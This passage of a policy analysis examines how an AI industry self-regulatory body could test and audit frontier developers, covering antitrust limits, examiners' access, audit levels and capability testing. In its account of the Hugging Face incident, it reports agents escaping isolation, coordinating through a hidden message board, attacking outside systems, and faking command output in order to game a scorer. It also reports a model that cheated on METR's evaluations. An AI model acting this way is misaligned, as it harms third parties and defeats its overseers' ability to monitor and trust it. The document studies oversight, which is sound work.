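Open-weight models pose a problem that wider membership would not solve. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, other people can remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines. Thomas would therefore put the duty on whoever deploys the model in the United States. The supervisor he proposes would keep a register of models that had passed its publicly funded tests. Deployers could use only registered models, and would have to declare, under penalty, that they had not weakened the safeguards or increased dangerous capabilities.

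Thomas would forbid cloud companies and resellers from offering closed foreign models, including Chinese ones, until the SRO had certified the US versions. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but get no vote on them. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still reach a blocked model. He expects the rules to work better for businesses, which account for most use and much of the risk.

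All of this requires a law. SAFA could invite a Chinese developer to take its tests, but it could do nothing if the developer refused. This matters less if SAFA's three founders build most of the models dangerous enough to worry about. Even then, the arrangement may not be stable, because each time a test delays a member's model, competitors outside SAFA gain ground and membership becomes harder to justify to shareholders. The same pressure led Anthropic to give up its pledge.

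### Why antitrust law matters

Congress gave FINRA legal protection as well as members. Andrew Tuch, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, points out in Le360, a Moroccan news site, that everything governing FINRA either went through Congress or came about under SEC supervision. A body that competitors set up themselves has no such protection and, according to the same article, would need a law to avoid accusations of collusion.

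Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) explains that courts usually treat agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal *per se*, so the companies cannot defend an agreement by showing that it did some good. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

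An agreement about when to release models can closely resemble an agreement to restrict output. Felstead applies this to a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which developers pause work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that decides to pause by itself runs little antitrust risk because it has made no agreement, and companies that pause because a law requires it are also safe. But competitors that sign a contract to pause together risk *per se* condemnation.

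Felstead also considers a version in which each developer separately hires the same auditor and promises to pause certain work if its own model fails or the auditor reports that a competitor's has. He thinks a court might still see this as a joint restriction of output, because one company's failed test would hold back another's products. An independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the developers an argument for applying the rule of reason. An industry body that set conditions for release would be in much the same position as the shared auditor.

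Pressuring outsiders would add to the risk. If SAFA's members agreed to deny computing power to any developer that refused its tests, the developer could sue them over what lawyers call a group boycott. A good motive might not help the members much. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case as a reason to doubt that safety benefits can offset harm to competition. Another describes a long history of industries using safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

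A voluntary body needs some way to penalize non-compliance, but the more firmly its members act together against a developer, the more they look like a cartel.

### Whether the companies need a waiver

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on 15 September that the company saw no need for an antitrust waiver to work with Anthropic and Google on safety, and cited the airline industry as a precedent, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks the companies have more room to coordinate than the debate suggests, and describes several existing routes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*.

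Several current and former officials broadly agree with Lehane. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, saying that genuine collaboration on safety and security needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, offered to meet with any laboratory that had a concern. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts also opposed an exemption, although many wanted the agencies to publish guidance.

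Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* takes the contrary view. It warns that a plaintiff could describe laboratories' commitments to slow down together as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing safe harbours give only partial protection. Some AI companies seem to share the worry. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

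The two sides are largely talking about different activities. Mondaq's analysis treats exchanges about incidents, model vulnerabilities and defences as similar to sharing cyber threat information, which the antitrust agencies accepted in a 2014 policy statement. It treats coordination on release timing, deployment conditions and technical standards as closer to an antitrust violation. OpenAI is therefore probably right about much of what SAFA would do, such as setting rules for incident reports. Its case is weakest for binding release conditions and penalties, which a body would need for its findings to have consequences.

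Much also depends on how the companies describe their work. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, says they have limited their options by talking about a slowdown, when they could have presented common safety protocols as the aim and slower releases as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, is less concerned because he thinks an agreement that prevents a catastrophe ultimately increases output.

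Common standards are risky if companies agree not to exceed them. Clubic reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to go beyond the legal minimum. SAFA's members would have to remain free to exceed its standards, for safety and to stay within the law.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they rely almost entirely on public statements. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a waiver, Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for one, and Lehane confirmed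 that joint work had begun. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the risk and went ahead.

*Buist v. Anthropic* may fail. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*, the plaintiffs accept that each company is free to slow down by itself, so they have to prove that the companies agreed to do so together. Executives can praise each other's essays without making such an agreement. But if the companies founded SAFA and signed binding release conditions, a future plaintiff could use the written agreement as evidence.

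### Ways to reduce the legal risk

Among other remedies, Felstead proposes expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which already guarantees the rule of reason for certain joint research and for standards organizations. Companies that notify the government under this law can also limit their potential damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. The act would probably cover joint work on safety tests. It excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, with a time limit and a transparent process for review.

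He also favours an exemption for sharing information about the risks of frontier models, modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a similar exemption covering information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts at theft by Chinese companies. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* reports that their proposal has gone into a defence bill. As described, the proposal would protect discussion of a dangerous model but not an agreement to hold that model back.

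Guidance would be quicker than legislation. Felstead wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to replace the guidelines on collaboration between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to sue. The department relaunched this programme on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew a letter it had given the firm Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987, as Lent and Schwartz (2026) discuss in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*. A letter can evidently last for decades, but a company cannot count on that. A letter also does not stop private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, from suing, though a court might find it persuasive.

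Thomas suggests that the president could, without a new law, use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers to form an early version of an SRO. The act lets the government organize industry for national defence. Section 708, as Felstead describes it, gives companies a defence against antitrust claims over actions taken to carry out such an agreement. The new body would write testing guidelines and send them to CAISI for approval, so it would have something like a supervisor from the beginning.

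This is the most promising short-term answer to the antitrust problem, but it would not make an unwilling developer join. It also depends on the president. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" in mid-September, according to eNCA, but he hosted the signing of the White House Accord two weeks later.

### Substitutes for a federal mandate

Lehane said industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. In September, however, TechCentral.ie considered federal AI legislation unlikely before the end of the year. Until Congress acts, other arrangements would have to perform some of a statute's functions. The table compares them on the three points where federal law binds brokers.

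| Substitute | Can a developer refuse? | Can it leave? | Can it rewrite the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract among members | Yes | On the terms it agreed to | Only with the other members' consent |
| Condition for federal contracts | Yes, if it gives up federal sales | Yes, at the same price | No |
| Condition for insurance | Yes, if it can do without the cover | Usually at renewal | No, but it can negotiate |
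| California's SB 53 | No, above the law's thresholds | Not while it stays above them | Yes, if it publishes the change and its reasons |
| EU AI Act | No, if it offers a covered model in the EU | Only by leaving the EU market | No |

A contract could keep members from leaving at a convenient moment. Developers could agree, for example, to give a year's notice and to let examiners finish any inspection already under way. SAFA could sue a member that broke the terms. But the contract would bind only those who signed it, and the members could weaken it whenever they all found it inconvenient. Penalties for leaving would also need careful drafting, given the antitrust risk.

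Customers and insurers could press companies that would never join to comply. Thomas would make compliance with CAISI-approved standards a condition of federal procurement. This would work best on developers that want government business and would have little effect on one that sells mainly to consumers or gives its models away. Insurers could require a clean audit before covering a developer against large claims, but to price that cover accurately they would need to know how often safeguards fail, and there are few past records of this.

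State laws come closer to a mandate. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so breaking a promise in the framework can also break the law. A developer may still change its framework, as Anthropic did, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken commitments quietly.

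New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for annual audits from 2028. Audits are the most useful of these duties for verification because someone other than the developer examines the evidence.

An early version of California's SB 813 would have put a certification scheme like Dean Ball's into state law. Another California bill, AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, provided for a state register of AI auditors. Neither bill would force developers to join SAFA. But if a state that requires audits accepted SAFA's qualifications for auditors, SAFA's standards would carry legal weight even for developers that had not joined.

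The EU AI Act has the widest reach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of Thomas's. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, including American and Chinese companies, even if it publishes the weights.

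A voluntary standard can also work alongside a compulsory duty, as it does under the Act. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, but it still has to obey the Act and must show compliance in another way. An American statute could give SAFA's standards a similar role, so that a developer outside SAFA would have to satisfy the government by some other means.

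## Examiners' access and commercial secrecy

A developer can join an industry body and still keep the body's examiners from the evidence they need. SAFA's examiners, or auditors it had qualified, would have no equivalent of FINRA's Rule 8210. They would have only the access each developer agreed to give, and developers have good commercial reasons to give little.

### What an examiner would need to see

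OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until its safeguards are sufficient. To verify compliance, an examiner would need at least five kinds of evidence, each containing information that a rival or a foreign intelligence service would want.

| Evidence | What it helps to establish | Why it is sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model from before the developer adds safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse | A thief would get a model willing to help with cyberattacks or weapons |
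| Training and evaluation logs | Whether the developer ran the promised tests, on which version and with what results | They reveal training methods, and some biological and cyber tests contain dangerous information |
| Records of internal use | Whether staff used the model before its safeguards were ready, and what it did | They reveal research plans and unreleased products |
| Security records | Whether the developer protected the model's weights | A list of unrepaired weaknesses would guide an attacker |
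| Interviews with staff | Whether the records are complete and whether managers overrode warnings | Staff know all of the above, and the company cannot edit what they say |

Much of what a FINRA examiner reads concerns customers' accounts and past trades, which would not help a rival run a better brokerage, although brokers do have secrets and some trading firms guard their algorithms closely. A leaked AI training method would still be useful to a rival, and an expert can remember the important parts of it.

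The sums involved are also much larger. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes AI companies as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible stock market listings. If a leaked method reduced such a company's value by a thousandth, the loss would be $1 billion, more than 13 times the total fines FINRA imposed in 2025. Such a developer would rather pay almost any plausible fine for refusing access than let the method leak.

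The people best able to read a training log often learned to do so at a rival developer, and may want to work at one again. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI both worried that evaluators working on their premises could take proprietary information to competitors. Someone familiar with the laboratories' past dealings told Reuters that the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the laboratories consider crucial intellectual property. For example, if a developer's reward system has taught a model to hide its mistakes, an examiner has to see how the rewards work, and a competitor would want the same information.

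Examiners also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one in which the model's owner and the examiner each need information that the other wants to keep private. An arrangement that protects only the developer's secrets would leave the examiner's side of this problem unsolved.

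### Levels of access and what they establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors take much of what the company tells them on trust at the lower levels, but check more of it themselves and look at the company as a whole at the higher ones. Some of the co-authors have an interest in seeing more of this work because they are employed by METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry it out. The scale is still useful because people use "audit" for very different amounts of access.

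An audit on this definition requires access to non-public information, so reading a company's published documents does not count as one. A reader can check whether the company has a safety framework, released a safety report on time or contradicted itself, but cannot learn anything the company has not described. The scoring of the White House commitments had the same limit.

Brundage and colleagues call the first level, AAL-1, the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. Auditors at this level rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Outside testers often get roughly this kind of access before a model is released. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes giving outside teams secure access to early versions of GPT-5 to test its ability to act autonomously, plan laboratory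 work and carry out cyberattacks.

Testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability by finding it, but if they find none, they may have lacked the time or skill. Some outside reviewers have had more than 20 working days with a model, some less than a week, and some no access before release. Reviewers usually cannot confirm that the version they tested is the one the company released, and they learn little about models the company uses only internally.

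At AAL-2, examiners see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. An examiner with this access could compare the evaluation logs with the published results and ask staff why a test was missing. Examiners with access to internal systems can also find problems that the company has missed. METR reports that one of its employees spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents, and that a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee later spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

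An AAL-2 audit would still miss a breach if the company deliberately withheld the relevant records. At AAL-3 auditors would assume less, and at AAL-4 they could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not consider either level technically or organizationally feasible yet. An industry body set up now would therefore have to assume that its members were not seriously trying to deceive it, an assumption that would be least safe for the members that most needed examining.

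These conclusions can also go out of date within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep assessments, reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring. If a self-regulatory body visited each developer only once a year, its findings might soon no longer describe the systems in use.

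### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of humans losing control of AI, investigated on OpenAI's premises. Their report describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

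Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had got round the isolation that OpenAI intended for them. The agents turned a shared software repository into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find clues about how the automated scorer worked. Many had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, so they were looking for ways to trick the scorer.

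OpenAI at first planned a two-day visit, starting on the evening of 29 July. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators questioned how OpenAI had compiled the data, and later noted that it was incomplete, the company invited them back for two more two-day visits in August. They received a broader set of transcripts only on the third visit. This set contained 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If the investigation had ended on schedule, it would have relied on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had picked.

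The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data.

They also checked whether the data was complete by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. If agents missing from the transcripts had sent 5% of the messages, a random sample of 100 would have only about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of including none of theirs. The investigators concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although many individual transcripts had small gaps. An industry body could use the same method whenever it has two sets of records that should match.

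The investigators could request data but could not search OpenAI's infrastructure. They could not query the unreleased model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. They also had to use GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for much of the analysis, because there was too much material for three people to read. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators saw no sign of deliberate deception in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed it.

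OpenAI set the investigation's dates, 26 June to 13 July. Those dates excluded the agents' use of message boards during training as early as May and their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope. The report therefore explains the agents' conduct in detail but does not address whether OpenAI had followed its safety framework.

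METR has said that a full investigation of an incident like the Hugging Face one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would have to examine whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work.

The investigators could always describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. Their private report contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI let them publish 30, so they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. According to the published report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the investigators' conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

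Wijk and colleagues also acknowledged that concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions and praised OpenAI's openness. The praise had some justification, since no law required the company to let them in and it gave them more data when they asked. But an examiner with a legal right of access would not need to worry that a harsh report might put future invitations at risk.

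### The embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-level access to a developer's systems and staff. Amodei promised in September that Anthropic would admit such evaluators, and Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence".

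Reuters' sources said that, in negotiations as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. By then, evaluators had published an open letter asking for control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it.

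On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Of these four agreements, Apollo's is described in the most detail, and its terms differ in several ways from METR's at Anthropic.

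| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Systems | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
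| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

Anthropic's terms are better for verification, but they exclude legally privileged material. Companies often have lawyers direct their internal investigations, which can make the records privileged, so an evaluator may miss the most candid account of a failure. Anthropic also gives most evaluators less access than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the first tier work on narrow questions and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

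At OpenAI, the greatest weakness is the rules on talking to staff. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

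Suppose an engineer outside the approved group knows that her team skipped a test. She cannot tell Apollo about it in confidence, and Apollo cannot publish her account unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence supports it. She may also have heard about the two colleagues who believe OpenAI fired them over their contact with evaluators. Formosa Deportiva reports that one of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". OpenAI has a reasonable interest in keeping casual remarks from being published as findings, but requiring assessors to look for corroboration would protect that interest without giving OpenAI a part in the process.

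Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of OpenAI's assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, in which staff discuss their work. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak with more employees. It also said that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

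The other three assessors have narrower or less clearly described roles. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure similar to what an employee has. (Mother Jones' parent organization has sued OpenAI.)

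These assessments could still uncover serious problems, and OpenAI chose assessors with relevant expertise. But they do not yet give the assessors the employee-level access that Altman promised. Apollo's four months will run until at least mid-March 2027. METR has published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report since its new access began. But it has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, so the new reviews do not show how much employee-level access adds.

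### Ways to protect secrets during an examination

A duty of confidentiality is the simplest protection. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, ranging from public information to what only certain METR staff may see. METR has had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An industry body holding several developers' secrets would be a far more attractive target.

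An examiner's duty of confidentiality needs an exception for breaches. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If everything an examiner learns on the premises counts as confidential, the examiner could not publish a finding that the developer broke its promise without that developer's consent. A self-regulatory body's contracts could instead let members protect technical details but state that the existence of a breach is never confidential.

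Restrictions on changing jobs would address the fear that examiners will take secrets to competitors. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors, which would also reduce the bias from employing people on loan from a member. But California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. The developers could agree among themselves not to hire examiners for a year, but such an agreement between competitors would itself create an antitrust risk.

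Reuters also reports a proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but a body with five members would need five separate teams of scarce experts. Its examiners would also find it harder to compare developers.

In a secure room, examiners read sensitive records on the developer's equipment and take out only what the developer has cleared. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting part of an audit team see certain information on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarize material too sensitive to share, but the Hugging Face investigation shows how much an examiner may then have to trust the summary. A secure room protects the developer better than the examiner, because the developer controls the equipment and may be able to see what the examiner searches for.

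Security clearances would help with dangerous biological and cyber material. They would do little to protect trade secrets, since a clearance governs access to the government's secrets and does not stop its holder from joining a rival developer. A government agency must also sponsor each applicant, so SAFA would probably need CAISI or another agency to sponsor its examiners. Most foreign citizens are ineligible, which would exclude many AI researchers.

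### Technical proof that a test took place

Technical proof could in principle replace some of the trust that these arrangements require. A developer can already compute a cryptographic hash of a model, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single parameter. If the developer gives the examiner one hash before a test and another at release, the examiner can compare them to tell whether the two models are identical without seeing either. This technique is mature and requires little computation, but the developer could still compute the hash from one model and run the test on another.

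Secure hardware can close that gap. A specially designed chip runs the test and signs a statement giving the hashes of the model, the test and the result. The examiner then checks the signature against the chip maker's key. Such chips are on the market, but using them to verify safety tests on frontier models is not established practice. Researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of secure hardware by tampering with the machine, which a developer that owns its servers has every opportunity to do.

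A zero-knowledge proof would avoid relying on the chip. It shows mathematically that a computation produced a certain result, and it reveals nothing else about the model. Researchers have produced such proofs for language models much smaller than those at the frontier, but the proofs took a great deal of computing time. If a proof took one minute for each token (the unit of text a model processes), proving a transcript of a million tokens would take nearly two years, and many transcripts in the Hugging Face case were longer. For now, this method is at the research stage, as are the two highest assurance levels.

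Even a perfect proof would show only that a particular test, run on a particular model, gave a particular result. The developer could have run the test 50 times and submitted the best result, unless the hardware also counted every run. The record may also be false. In at least 96 of the Hugging Face transcripts, agents had altered the apparent output of their commands before it entered the record. A signature on those transcripts would have proved only that nobody changed them afterwards.

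### How secrecy limits checks on the examiner

Most of the evidence has to stay private, so the public would usually see only a summary. METR has tried to make such summaries easier to trust. When Anthropic published a redacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work, METR (2026) read the unredacted version and publicly assessed the scope of the redactions and the reasons for them. For its first *Frontier Risk Report*, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI private reports on their own models. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report.

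This is better than letting a company describe its own redactions, but it requires the public to trust METR instead of the developer. Readers of the Hugging Face report cannot check whether the missing information was unimportant, though they can check a few facts against other sources. For example, Hugging Face's own account of when it cut off the intruders matches the investigators' analysis. No comparable outside record exists for an internal test that a developer skipped.

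Secrecy can cancel out the benefit of better access. Suppose examiners detect 90% of the breaches for which they see the evidence. Under an open arrangement, they see the evidence for half of all breaches and publish 95% of what they detect. Under a confidential one, they see the evidence for 95% of breaches but publish only half of what they detect. Either way, the public hears about 43% of breaches (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95), and an outsider who thought a breach was 30% likely should still think it about 20% likely after a clean report. The confidential arrangement therefore gives the public no better reason to believe the developer, though it may still make the developer safer, because its managers learn about more problems and can fix them.

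A second institution could ease the trade-off by reading what the public cannot. Brundage and colleagues would send full reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. SAFA's planned qualifications for auditors could provide some of this oversight, but qualifying an auditor doesn't involve rereading the evidence behind a particular report. Unless SAFA or a government agency had the right to reread that evidence, the public could not tell a careless examiner's clean report from a careful one's.

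## Whether examiners could judge compliance from technical evidence

When a broker records that a customer bought 100 shares, the customer has a confirmation of the trade, and the firm that sold the shares and the clearing house that settled the trade each have their own record. An examiner who compares these records can usually spot an invented trade, because a dishonest broker would have to falsify records that others keep.

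When a developer claims that its new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, no customer or counterparty holds a matching record against which an examiner could check the claim. With complete access to the test logs, an examiner could confirm that the developer ran a test and that the model failed it, but could not rule out that a more skilful tester would have got a different result. SAFA's examiners could therefore review all the evidence and still miss a breach, even if its members hid nothing.

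### Five kinds of commitment

This problem is more serious for some of a developer's commitments than for others. Most commitments in safety frameworks fall into five kinds, and each kind needs different evidence.

| Commitment | Example | Evidence that would settle it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Test every new model before release | Dated logs, minutes of meetings, interviews | Records may be incomplete |
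| Capability threshold | The model has not reached a dangerous level | Tests by skilled people using the model at its strongest | A low score may reflect a weak test |
| Safeguards | Safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | Sustained attacks on the safeguards, and an agreed level of tolerable risk | Nobody has agreed how much is enough |
| Security of weights | A certain class of attacker cannot steal the model | Access logs, checks of settings, simulated break-ins | A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place |
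| Internal use | Staff do not use the model for certain work until safeguards are ready | Usage logs, computing records, interviews | Much of the use is by AI agents that no one is watching closely |

Checking that a developer followed a procedure is close to ordinary auditing, and an accountant who knew little about AI could do most of it. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes how an outside reviewer could do this. The company or a contractor first translates each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that are either in place or not. One mock example concerns a safety case, a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough. To keep it accurate after release, the company might name two employees to monitor it, review the possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each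 new release. The reviewer tests a random selection of such controls and notes any deviations.

Security also has an established auditing profession. Homewood and colleagues note that Anthropic holds an outside certification under ISO 27001, an information security standard, and that OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security controls. Such a certificate is good evidence that a company manages its security in an orderly way, but much weaker evidence that it could keep out a foreign intelligence service. A successful simulated break-in shows that the weights are not secure, but a failed one may only mean that the attackers were not good enough.

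Examiners might be able to check claims about internal use partly against outside records. Running a large model takes a lot of computing power, and a developer that rents its chips leaves usage records with the cloud company. If the developer claimed that nobody used a model before a certain date, heavy unexplained computing in the preceding weeks would be a reason to ask questions. The cloud company's records would not show what the chips were doing, though, so examiners would still need the developer's own logs.

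Assessing capability thresholds and the adequacy of safeguards requires scientific judgement. Suppose a safeguard fails on 0.3% of attempts to bypass it. Testers who made 1,000 independent attempts would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.997^1000), yet a million attempts by users would produce about 3,000. Real attackers also share the methods that work. An examiner who knew the exact failure rate would still have to decide whether the safeguard was "sufficient". The dispute over Claude Fable 5 was partly of this kind, because it concerned how serious a known weakness was.

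### The limits of capability tests

To prove that a model lacks a capability, testers must assume that they drew out its best performance, which researchers call elicitation. A model may score badly because its safeguards made it refuse, because the instructions were poor, or because the harness (the software that lets it use tools and work in steps) did not suit it. Testers can reduce these problems with good access, but much uncertainty can remain, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

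METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI gave it the final version, another version without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR then began its standard test, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The test produces a "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. This is different from how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

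METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol did not work because the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR scored the cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
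|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

At eight hours a day, the lowest figure is about a day and a half of work and the highest is nearly seven weeks. None of the three scoring rules is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding those attempts seems fairer, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

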